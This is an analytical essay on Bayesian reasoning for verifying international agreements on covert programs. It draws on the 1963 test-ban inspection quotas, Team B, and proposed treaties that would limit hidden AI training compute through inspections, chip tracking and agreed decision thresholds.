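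No search result can change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. Six clean searches would lower a prior of 99% to below 1%, but a prior of 100% leaves no probability for innocence, so Bayes' rule gives 100% after every search. Few officials would state a prior of 0 or 1 outright, but some behave as if they had one.

### What Blackwell, Dubins and Aumann proved

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general convergence result in 1962. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a formal statement. Two people watch the same endless series of observations, and each has a probability for every way the series could continue. The distance between their forecasts $P$ and $Q$ is the largest disagreement they have about any event $D$:

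$$d(P,Q) = \sup_D |P(D) - Q(D)|$$

$P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$ if $P$ gives zero probability to every event that $Q$ gives zero probability. In that case, the person who holds $P$ can be certain that the distance will shrink to zero as observations accumulate. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that this condition is also essentially necessary, which generalizes the trouble with priors of 0 and 1.

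The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement takes, so it could take longer than any treaty lasts. The certainty is also only the forecaster's own. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the result, on its usual Bayesian reading, is about a person's beliefs and does not connect them to reality. For a verifier, the main limitation is that the theorem guarantees agreement only about future observations. The two people might both expect every later search to be clean and still disagree about whether there is anything to find.

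Robert Aumann's "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976) proves that if two people start with the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two received different information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

Suppose two analysts share a prior of 10%. One learns that a search that misses 20% of programs has found nothing, and lowers the estimate to 2.2%. The other hears from a defector whose story is five times as likely if there is a program as if there isn't, and raises the estimate to 36%. If they announce their estimates, and each knows what sort of evidence the other might have had, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The search multiplies the odds by 0.2 and the defector's story multiplies them by 5, so the two cancel and both analysts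 return to 10%.

Two governments could not infer each other's evidence from their stated probabilities unless they shared a prior. Without one, a stated 36% might come from a good source or from a high prior, and the listener couldn't tell which. Either government might also lie about its number. Aumann's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect Washington and Beijing to agree after exchanging views, and continued disagreement would not show that either was irrational.

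### When they also disagree about the search

The two verifiers above agreed on the miss probability. In practice, people who expect cheating usually expect skilled concealment too. Suppose the relaxed verifier, whose prior is still 2%, thinks the search detects 90% of programs, while the suspicious one, whose prior is still 40%, thinks it detects 30%. The table gives the posterior after one clean search for each combination of prior and detection rate.

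| Prior | Search detects 90% | Search detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 32% |

After the clean search, the relaxed verifier is at 0.2% and the suspicious one at 32%, so the ratio between their probabilities has grown from 20 to more than 150. If the suspicious verifier accepted the relaxed verifier's detection figure, the 32% would fall to about 6%, and the remaining disagreement would come entirely from their priors. The detection figure also affects how many searches are needed. A verifier who starts at 40% needs two clean searches to get below 1% if each detects 90% of programs, and 12 if each detects 30%.

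An analyst's prior and their estimate of how likely a search is to miss a program often both depend on how they see the other government. An analyst who sees it as patient, disciplined and hostile will expect it to cheat and to do so competently. Suppose a suspicious verifier thinks the government is equally likely to be skilled or clumsy. A skilled government has a 60% chance of running a program, which a search would miss 90% of the time. A clumsy one has a 20% chance, and a search would miss its program 10% of the time. Averaging the two inputs separately gives a prior of 40% and a miss probability of 50%, and so a posterior of 25% after a clean search. That is too low. If a program exists, there is a 75% chance that the government is skilled, so the search would miss the program 70% of the time and the correct posterior is 32%.

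The correlation between expecting a government to cheat and expecting it to hide a program well can be reasonable, but it can also be a habit of mind, since these are separate questions. To judge how well a government would hide a program, a relaxed verifier has to suppose that one exists, however unlikely that seems. A suspicious verifier needs evidence that the government is skilled at hiding programs, beyond its seeming untrustworthy. Even people working from the same model can disagree, as the *AI 2040* team did about its estimates of covert projects.

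### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, American officials argued about both the prior and the miss probability while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had offered two or three on-site inspections a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that the United States had already lowered its request from 12–20 inspections to 8–10. By April it was asking for seven.

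The Soviet limit of three inspections had little to do with detection. Khrushchev told Kennedy that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he had accepted a quota only to reach agreement. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the official record, he often maintained that more than three inspections would amount to spying. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to him in April that the gap between three and seven reflected "two different lines of reasoning". Their letter is reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963).

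The American number did start from the problem of telling tests from earthquakes, but officials disagreed about how many suspicious events to expect:

- William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records his view that intelligence might eliminate as many as half.
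- Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used a figure of about 60, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).
- The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) cited an Air Force estimate of 170 shallow events a year, of which instruments could reliably identify only 20 as earthquakes. They counted the other 150 as suspicious.

The Chiefs refused to cross an event off the list just because it occurred somewhere remote or difficult to test in. They wrote that such criteria would help only on the "unrealistic assumption" that the Soviets were not trying to evade. If the United States assumed that events in the Arctic were not tests, it would invite the Soviets to test there.

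Critics who called the absence of evasion unrealistic were right about the miss probability, since an estimate that assumes no evasion does not apply to tests that the Soviets would try to hide. But they were also taking a position on the prior that the seismic data did not support.

In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith estimated the chance that inspections would discover a violation. McNamara had named the probabilities of four steps, all of which must succeed: instruments detect the event, someone selects it for inspection, the inspected area includes the test site, and inspectors find the evidence. Smith calculated a 1 in 100 chance of discovery with five inspections under fairly conservative assumptions, and 3 in 100 with six under fairly liberal ones. A sixth inspection can raise the chance of selecting a given event by only a fifth, so nearly all of the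 threefold difference came from the assumptions.

McNamara nevertheless thought six, or eight to ten, inspections gave a high enough probability to rule out a significant test. John McCone, the director of the CIA, believed that careful planning and scattered sites would let the Soviets complete a useful series of tests without being caught. Some of the disagreement was about what counted as cheating. Foster's staff accepted that one test or a few small ones could escape detection, but thought a meaningful series would not.

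A rough calculation shows how much the choice between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose there are 60 suspicious events in a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose events at random and detect a real test half the time they inspect one. That success rate is a little generous, given the Chiefs' estimate of how often inspectors would search the wrong area. Three inspections would then have a 12% chance of exposing the test series, and seven would have a 26% chance.

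| Prior for a secret series | After a clean year with three inspections | After a clean year with seven |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 37% | 33% |

The four extra inspections change the posterior far less than the choice of prior does, and a senator who began at 40% would not have been reassured by either number. The negotiators still had reason to argue over the quota, since a larger one might deter some tests and good intelligence about which events to inspect would improve the results in both columns.

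In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko argues that if the United States could halve the number of inspections it demanded, it had never had a basis for the original number. Foster credits better technology for the reduction but concedes that political judgments came into play. He also objects that with three inspections a year, the United States would have to save one until almost the end of the year, leaving only two for the rest of it. *Proving the Negative*, Daley's 2026 article in War on the Rocks, treats both numbers as political judgments. That seems right about the final figures, though Foster's and the Chiefs' estimates show that technical work set the range.

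Officials' policy positions, as well as their priors, may have influenced their estimates. At a meeting in April, General Maxwell Taylor, speaking for the Chiefs, said that a test ban was not in the national interest, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). An organization that opposes a treaty has a reason to doubt the inspections, while Foster's agency had a reason to trust them. In July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his meeting with the Western envoys. The two sides settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

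### Programs that no search can reach

The suspicious verifier's numbers so far are based on each search having an independent chance of finding a program. But some programs stay hidden however often inspectors look, as North Korea's secret enrichment work did in the 1990s. A search for AI data centers may never find a cluster on a military base that inspectors cannot enter.

Let $u$ be the share of possible programs beyond the search's reach. Even if inspectors search until they would have found every other program, the posterior cannot fall below

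$$\text{floor} = \frac{p\,u}{p\,u + 1 - p}$$

If the prior probability of a program is 40% and searches cannot reach half of all possible programs, repeated clean searches lower the probability toward 25% (0.2 divided by 0.8) but never below it. If each search finds 80% of the reachable programs, the first clean result lowers the probability from 40% to 28.6%, and the second lowers it to 25.7%. All later clean searches together can lower it by less than one more percentage point.

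| Share out of reach | Floor with a 2% prior | Floor with a 40% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 25% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 11.8% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

To go from a prior of 40% to below 1%, a verifier would have to believe that the search could eventually reach more than 98% of possible programs. Few real searches of a large country could justify that belief.

The top row also shows how little the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees here. The two verifiers agree about how the search works, and neither has ruled anything out. After many clean searches, both are nearly certain that the next one will be clean, so their forecasts have merged, as the theorem requires. But they still put the probability of a program at 1% and 25%, and more searches of the same kind will not bring them closer.

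### When nobody is sure what a signal means

Two people may also be unsure how to interpret the evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study this case in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. In the standard model, each person knows how often a signal appears when a hypothesis is true and how often when it is false, so the long-run frequency reveals whether the hypothesis is true. In their model, each person is unsure of those frequencies and considers every frequency at least slightly possible, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

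After enough signals, both people know the actual frequency $\rho$. The posterior odds then settle at

$$\text{prior odds} \times \frac{f_1(\rho)}{f_0(\rho)}$$

where $f_1(\rho)$ is how much weight the person had given to that frequency if there is a program, and $f_0(\rho)$ if there is none.

Suppose sensors across a country show unexplained power use at 4% of large buildings. Two analysts had each put the probability of a hidden training program at 10%. One thinks a 4% rate is three times as likely in a country with hidden data centers, and raises her estimate to 25%. The other thinks it is three times as likely in a country with an old power grid and nothing to hide, and lowers his to 3.6%. Ten thousand more readings would confirm the 4% rate but change neither estimate.

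Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any version of the standard model, an arbitrarily small amount of doubt about the meaning of signals can leave both people almost certain that they will end up disagreeing significantly. Each is almost sure of learning the truth and almost sure that the other will not. This can happen because each person's final belief depends on the ratio of $f_1$ to $f_0$, and two people whose beliefs look nearly identical can have very different ratios at the frequency that actually occurs.

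The result shows only that some small doubts have this effect. In the paper's main example, people still come to agree if the probability of a surprising frequency falls off very quickly, as in a normal distribution, but not if it falls off slowly. Slow decline seems to describe AI verification better, since nobody has tested these searches against a real hidden program. However, the paper also shows that beliefs can stay close for long periods before they separate. A verifier with a few dozen search results may never reach that point, and an ordinary dispute about the miss probability is probably the bigger practical problem.

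In their model, a signal can also change meaning as it accumulates. Nuclear residue at one site is strong evidence of a secret weapons program, and residue at three sites looks conclusive, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest a faulty instrument. An inspection record can similarly be too clean. If hundreds of data centers never had a late form or a miscounted rack, an experienced inspector might wonder whether the records had been falsified.

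### When a clean result moves people apart

That inspector would become more suspicious after a spotless inspection, while a colleague might become less suspicious. Psychologists use the term "belief polarization" for cases where people with opposing views see the same evidence and each becomes more confident in their own view. Many have treated this as irrational, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when it is rational.

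If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio and must update their beliefs in the same direction. They can update in opposite directions only if they disagree about some other factor that affects the evidence directly rather than through the hypothesis. In one of the paper's examples, two onlookers at an unfinished chess game agree that white is winning but draw opposite conclusions about which player is stronger, because they disagree about who is playing white.

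For inspectors, the additional factor could be a leak of their travel plans. Suppose both verifiers accept the probabilities in this table and think a leak is equally likely whether or not a program exists.

| | Spotless result if there is a program | Spotless result if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Plans leaked | 90% | 60% |
| Plans stayed secret | 20% | 60% |

An honest state produces some minor discrepancy 40% of the time, whereas a cheater with advance warning removes discrepancies before the search. The suspicious verifier puts the chance that the search plans leaked at 90%, and the relaxed one puts it at 10%. A clean search then raises the suspicious verifier's probability of cheating from 40% to 48% and lowers the relaxed verifier's from 2% to 0.9%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they disagree about whether the plans leaked, which they could investigate separately.

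Jern and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities to see whether such cases were rare. In the three simple structures that allow divergence, it occurred in roughly 5% to 12% of trials. The same paper reconsiders several famous experiments. In one from 1991, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that operators had safely contained, and each group became surer of its view. Supporters may have expected breakdowns and taken the containment as proof of safety, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant would have no breakdowns. Jern and colleagues say that the participants may not have reasoned like this, but that the experiments cannot rule it out. *Rational Irrationality* applies the same kind of model to polarization over climate change.

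The philosopher Kevin Dorst objects in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal their best estimate of their future rational opinion, even if they hold background beliefs of the kind Jern and colleagues describe. He calls this requirement the martingale property in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. People may still end up further apart, but they cannot rationally predict which way their own opinion will go. Dorst argues that predictable polarization can be rational, but he has to give up the standard assumptions to do so.

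Before the inspection, the suspicious verifier puts the probability of a clandestine program at 40% and expects a spotless result 69% of the time. If a spotless result would raise the probability to 48%, a result with a few discrepancies must lower it to 22%, because the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal 40%. A verifier who would take a spotless record as a sign of staging and a messy one as a sign of cheating violates this requirement, whatever they believe about leaks.

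### "They hid it well"

The same averaging separates sound and unsound uses of the most common reply to a clean search, that the other side must have hidden its program well. Before the search, the probability that it will leave must average out to the prior:

$$p = P(\text{clean})\,p_{\text{clean}} + P(\text{find})\,p_{\text{find}}$$

The suspicious verifier starts at 40% and thinks the search detects 30% of programs. That implies a 12% chance of a find, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 88% chance of a clean result. The average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by their chances, must equal the original 40%, so a clean result has to lower the probability to about 32%. The probability can stay at 40% only if the search had no chance of finding anything, and then the verifier had no reason to ask for it.

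Good concealment can explain why the probability falls so little, but it cannot make an ordinary clean search count in favor of a program. The verifier has to judge how good the concealment is before seeing the result. If a verifier says in January that a search would detect 90% of programs, and in March, after it finds nothing, that it could have detected only 30%, the posterior rises from 6% to 32% without any new evidence about the site. New information about the search, such as the discovery that a satellite was out of position, can justify such a change. The clean result itself cannot, because the Bayesian update already accounts for it.

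A clean search is also evidence about concealment. In the earlier example, the government was equally likely to be skilled or clumsy. After a clean search, the probability that it is skilled rises from 50% to 53%. If there is a program, the chance that it belongs to a skilled government rises from 75% to 96%, because a search would have exposed almost all the clumsy ones. An analyst can correctly say that if a program exists, it is very well hidden, but the probability that one exists has still fallen from 40% to 32%. The error is to drop the "if" and treat the clean search as a sign of a hidden program. American analysts did this before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they took the failure to find weapons as a sign of successful deception.

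Any program that the first search missed is also harder to find. A second search of the same kind would detect only about 13% of such programs, and a second clean result would lower the probability from 32% to 29%. A suspicious verifier who barely responds to that result may be reasoning correctly, even if they look stubborn to others.

Analysts can test the claim that a government hid a data center well by asking what else it would have had to hide. A data center needs chips, power, builders and engineers, so the government would also have had to conceal purchases and staff. If analysts look for those traces and find none, the probability should fall again. If they instead respond to each absence by assuming a more skillful government, they have stopped testing the belief. They can also apply the argument to a state that nobody suspects. Perfect concealment would explain a clean search of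 New Zealand just as well, so it can't distinguish a guilty state from an innocent one.

### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In 1976 the director of central intelligence let Team B, a group of outside experts led by the historian Richard Pipes, challenge the official estimates of Soviet strategy. The team's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organizers deliberately chose members known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

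One chapter covers Soviet efforts to find American missile submarines. According to the official estimate, the Soviets had little chance of being able to detect and track them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B replied that the Soviets had been investing heavily since the mid-1960s in methods that did not rely on sound, such as detecting a submarine's wake or magnetic field. Given that investment, the team found it "difficult to understand" that no system had yet appeared, and suggested that the Soviets might already have some in service.

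A similar argument is reasonable. Heavy spending raises the prior that a system exists, and American analysts who understood the technology poorly might well have failed to recognize one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spending justified a 30% prior for a working system, and that American intelligence would have missed it 60% of the time. Seeing no system would then lower the probability to about 20%, which is still a serious possibility. Team B thought deployment might explain the absence, and gave too little attention to the more ordinary explanation that the research had not worked.

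Later information doesn't fully settle the argument. Soviet attack submarines carried a device for detecting wakes, according to GeoGarage (2017), so Team B may have been right that some such systems were in use. But a sensor that can pick up a wake is far less capable than a system that can find missile submarines across an ocean, which the official estimate had called unlikely. A 1974 American intelligence report also expressed doubt that these methods would work at long range.

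The report's overall alarm is weak evidence because anyone who knew how the organizers had picked the team could have predicted that it would find the threat greater than the official estimates did. By Dorst's rule, that conclusion alone should not have changed anyone's estimate of the threat. The report's particular arguments could still be good, and some readers still think they were. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints extracts with an approving introduction, which credits the team with exposing the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones.

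Team B had a stronger case against the official estimate's confidence. The drafters had acknowledged serious gaps in what they knew about Soviet research, yet they forecast a decade of Soviet failure. Team B suspected that a wish to protect the American submarine program had influenced them. It asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the answer, and until then would say only that the probability of Soviet success was not zero.

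## Making decisions when the parties do not share a prior

Governments that disagree about the probability of a covert training program may still agree on how to respond. The decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and a wide range of probabilities can lead to the same choice.

### When acting is worthwhile

After a search, a government can act against the suspected state or leave it alone. Let $C_1$ be the cost of acting against an innocent state and $C_2$ the cost of ignoring a real program. If the posterior is $q$, acting risks an average loss of $(1-q)C_1$, and doing nothing risks $qC_2$. Acting is worthwhile when $qC_2$ is larger, that is, when

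$$q > \frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}$$

If ignoring a real program is as bad as acting against an innocent state, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the program exists. If ignoring a real program is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A government that wants the posterior below 1% before it relaxes is implicitly using roughly this ratio.

The threshold is different for each response. A polite question does little harm if the state is innocent, while an air strike could start a war. $C_2$ also varies, because it should include only the harm that the response would prevent, minus the harm from any retaliation. The table uses made-up figures for a program that would do 1,000 units of harm if everyone ignored it.

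| Response | Cost if the state is innocent | Harm prevented if it is guilty | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Demand an inspection | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Impose broad sanctions | 200 | 600 | 25% |
| Attack the suspected site | 3,000 | 900 | 77% |

Suppose two allies have priors of 2% and 40%, and a search that misses 20% of programs finds nothing. Their posteriors are 0.4% and 11.8%, which still differ by a factor of almost 30, but under the losses assumed here neither ally should want sanctions, let alone an attack. They disagree only about whether to ask questions and send inspectors again, and the ally with the lower prior could agree to that without losing much.

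### High stakes that sound like a high prior

Warnings about secret programs are often about $C_2$, even when they sound like claims about probability. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney argued in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Cheney was not saying that the help was likely. But his rule goes further than high stakes can justify because it ignores $C_1$, and a 1% chance that justifies asking questions may be far too low to justify starting a war.

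Team B fell back on the claim that the probability of a Soviet breakthrough was not zero. That claim likewise supports action only if the breakthrough would have been disastrous.

Listeners can easily mistake worry about the consequences of missing a program for a belief that one is likely to exist. Suppose one official puts the posterior probability of a program at 2% and thinks missing it would be 99 times as bad as a false accusation. Another puts the probability at 10% but thinks missing it would be only four times as bad. The first official's threshold for acting is 1%, so she wants to act, while her colleague's is 20%, so he doesn't. Anyone who heard only their recommendations would probably guess that she thought cheating more likely than he did.

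More searches that find nothing and evidence about motive help reassure an official who has a high prior. An official who is worried about the stakes may get more from measures that limit the damage a hidden program could do. It would help if officials wrote down a probability before anyone discussed responses, and then said how low it would have to fall for them to stop worrying.

### Reporting the evidence without the prior

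Inspectors can stay out of the argument about priors by reporting only the likelihood ratio. Some forensic scientists already do this. In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes issued guidelines that tell experts to report how probable their findings are under each side's account and leave the rest to the court. An inspectorate could report that a clean result is five times as probable without a program as with one. Each government would then divide its own prior odds that a program exists by five. The inspectorate would accuse nobody, which should appeal to it because it has to treat its members alike.

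Part of the ratio is simple arithmetic. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a paper on auditing AI-written documents, models an auditor who checks $b$ randomly chosen claims out of $n$, of which $f$ are false. The document passes if the auditor finds no false claim. The chance that a bad document passes is

$$m = \binom{n-f}{b} \bigg/ \binom{n}{b}$$

The same formula applies to buildings. If inspectors visit 40 of a country's 200 large industrial buildings at random, they miss a program housed in one building 80% of the time, but miss one spread over four buildings only 41% of the time, because they need to find just one of the four. These figures assume that inspectors recognize a data center when they visit one and that nobody knows in advance which buildings they will visit.

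The rest of the ratio takes judgment. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, objected in 2017 that an expert's likelihood ratio depends on the expert's own assumptions, so a court should not simply adopt it. The objection applies strongly to hidden computing. A government that thinks a search detects 90% of programs would give a clean result a ratio of 0.1, and one that thinks it detects 30% would give it 0.7. An inspectorate that announced 0.2 would satisfy neither. It could do better by publishing separate ratios for each program size and for careful and careless concealment, so that governments could see which assumption they were rejecting.

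Readers may also mistake the likelihood ratio for the probability that a program exists, much as they misread the AI-text detector's score in *Who Wrote This?*. If a search with an 80% detection rate found nothing, a newspaper might report an 80% chance that the country had no program. That figure would be far too low if the prior probability of a program was 5%.

### The break-even prior

Inspectors could publish the posterior for a range of priors. Historical records suggest a ten-year prior of roughly 2% to 18% for a large AI power. If a search that would miss 20% of programs finds nothing, the posteriors run from 0.4% to 4.2%. If the government's threshold is 5%, its officials don't need to settle which prior in that range is right.

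The calculation can also run backwards. If a government acts when the posterior exceeds $t$, a clean search is enough to reassure it when its prior was below

$$p^* = \frac{t}{t + m(1-t)}$$

This is the break-even prior. With a 5% threshold and a miss probability of 0.2, it is about 21%. Most officials would find it hard to say whether their prior is 8% or 12%, but many could say whether it is above or below 21%. The table gives the break-even prior for other thresholds and searches.

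| Action threshold | Search misses 10% | Search misses 20% | Search misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 34% | 21% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 71% | 56% | 33% |

Inspectors should also give the break-even prior as a range, because nobody knows $m$ very well. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their satellite detection threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single analysis, and that researchers have done too little work on active concealment. If the true miss probability were 50%, the break-even prior at a 5% threshold would fall from 21% to 9.5%. A government with a prior of 9% would still barely be reassured, but one with a prior of 18% would not.

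Calculating a break-even prior doesn't change anyone's mind. The ally with a prior of 40%, well above the break-even 21%, would still worry. But it would have to defend its 40% openly, and the record of past treaties offers little support for a figure that high.

### Agreeing in advance what a result means

Parties can also decide before a search how they will read each possible result. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in part for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Neither could predict the size of an explosion exactly, so they recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. But they did not settle how to convert seismic readings into kilotons, and they argued about it for much of the 1980s.

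An AI agreement could specify the detection rate that both sides expect for a hidden site of each size, how long a state may take to explain an anomaly, and what happens if it refuses a visit. A government that wanted to lower its estimate of the detection rate after a clean result would then have to identify something that went wrong. Wagman proposes a similar pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that the two sides would set without having to trust each other.

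A text can bind what governments do but not what they believe, so a government that privately thinks a rival is cheating will look for a way out of any agreed reading. A cheater can also use published thresholds and research on detection to work out how much it can get away with. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that its catalog of methods could serve as a guide for evaders.

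The agreed responses are probably the least developed part. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and leave open what response would deter a violation. The closest thing Washington and Beijing have to an agreed response is their AI incident channel, which Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described when it was still a proposal as a way to report incidents that threaten national security. Both governments could want early warning of an incident, but agreeing on what a suspicious search result means is harder because one of them will be the suspect.

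### Assuming that the other side will cheat

An agreement can avoid most of the argument about motive by assuming that the other side will try to cheat and limiting what cheating can achieve. Before a search, the expected harm from a covert program is $p \cdot m \cdot H$, where $H$ is the harm an undetected program would do. Setting $p = 1$ leaves $m \cdot H$, and the agreement's designers can try to reduce both $m$ and $H$. The rules would be the same for every member, so nobody has to say which government seems dishonest.

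Suppose a government believes that an open AI race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a covert program, with few chips and few researchers, has a 2% chance of causing one. Even if the government is certain that its rival will cheat, an agreement lowers its estimate of the risk from 10% to 2%. The government would still have to weigh that reduction against the disadvantage of falling behind the cheater.

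Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and want to halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks because they think it could cause human extinction. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject any plan in which chip owners come forward voluntarily.

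One draft agreement bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. It also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, so a cheater would gain little from one such cluster but might gain more by linking many.

A November 2025 post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog took up the objection that countries inside the agreement would cheat. The bluntest version of the objection is that China always breaks its word and would run a secret project that nobody could detect. The post considers whether verification would work against a government that wanted to cheat and whether the punishment would deter one, without defending China's record.

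The author thinks inspectors could locate the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. "Nobody knows" how many they would miss, but the author guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, a number that should fall as chips wear out. In a year, 10,000 H100s could perform about $10^{26}$ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit. With 500,000, a state could perform about $6 \times 10^{27}$, roughly four times Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run. If the number is near the upper end, counting chips would not by itself keep a covert program small.

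The draft therefore also restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would make a hidden cluster 243 times as effective after five years. The post's author guesses that progress would slow to about a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, which would reduce the five-year gain to about sixfold. Inspectors would try to track those researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside AI companies. They could not rely on chip limits to stop the research, because about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

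The guess about 500 people is already dated. The author wrote that humans still did most AI research and that verification would become harder if this changed. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, and a government could run them in secret more easily than it could recruit a team of well-known scientists.

The draft's enforcement measures begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and members may go as far as disrupting another country's AI development. The post says more explicitly that this could include destroying AI infrastructure. Its author expects that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would make such threats and mean them. If so, the expected loss from being caught would be enormous, and few governments would start a program.

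But the prior matters again in enforcement, because bombing a data center requires a judgment about who is cheating, while monitoring everyone's chips does not. A leader who thinks a missed program would be 99 times as bad as a mistaken attack would attack once the posterior probability of a program exceeded 1%. A suspicious government's posterior can easily remain above 1% after two clean searches of an innocent state. The threat that deters cheating could therefore start a war over a program that doesn't exist, unless the parties agree on how much evidence an attack requires.

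### Cost, intrusion and uncertain capabilities

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, surrender the American lead, and hurt the industry and financial markets, with the most harm at the start. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, notes that the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers switch back on. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that also starts from pessimistic assumptions, gives a fairly hopeful assessment of states' ability to verify many kinds of agreement, though some only after major investment.

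The next objection is intrusion. Inspectors with constant access to chips could learn commercial and military secrets, and a government could misuse a system for tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues accept both risks, but reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously. An article in Lawfare suggests privacy-preserving computation as a technical remedy. A state could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other side that the result was correct, without revealing the data. This could make inspections of declared data centers much easier to accept, but it would not help find undeclared ones, because inspectors first have to know where the chips are.

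The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the design replaces one uncertain estimate with another. It no longer depends on the probability that a government will cheat, but it does depend on how much computing power is dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows this, which is why they set the limit low. They also warn of sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

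Even the ordinary rate is in dispute. At the threefold and sixfold rates, a capability that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 or 280 after two years. According to a December 2025 analysis on MIRI's blog, the rate might be 60-fold for catching up with a capability someone else has already reached, in which case three chips would be enough. These chip estimates differ by up to a factor of 400, while the priors, which range from 2% to 18%, differ by up to a factor of nine.

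Assuming that the other side will cheat still has an advantage, because researchers can run experiments on capability but not on another government's intentions. One suggestion is that international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a covert one might have, to see how far it gets. The MIRI post expresses mixed feelings about this, since the project could be a sensible security exercise or could produce what the treaty is meant to prevent.

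### What a joint Chinese and Western group proposes

On November 24 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by 12 authors from China and Western countries. They present verification as a way for countries to make shared safety commitments with greater confidence that others are keeping them. They think this could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China can cooperate. The mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity, and they expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of governments and industry.

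Greater confidence is a modest goal, and a realistic one, because it doesn't require governments with different priors to arrive at the same number.

The paper could still help the two governments share some assumptions. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, using oversight, technical proofs or the infrastructure itself. If both governments agreed on the claim, they would at least be estimating the probability of the same violation. Claims about declared data centers will be much easier to check than the claim that no undeclared ones exist.

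The paper also discusses research and development on verification that both countries could trust, which seems the most promising route to an agreed miss probability. In 1988, measurements at the Soviet test site did more to settle the dispute over explosive yields than years of argument had. The equivalent for AI might be an exercise in which each country hides 20 mock data centers and the other searches for them. If the searchers found 16, the miss probability under the Jeffreys rule would be about 21%, and the break-even prior for a 5% threshold would be about 20%.

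Neither government would use its best hiding places in an exercise, so searches would probably miss a real program more often than they missed the simulated one. The exercise also couldn't establish how likely either government is to cheat. A government with a prior of 40% would still want a second clean search, but it would have fewer grounds for dismissing the first.
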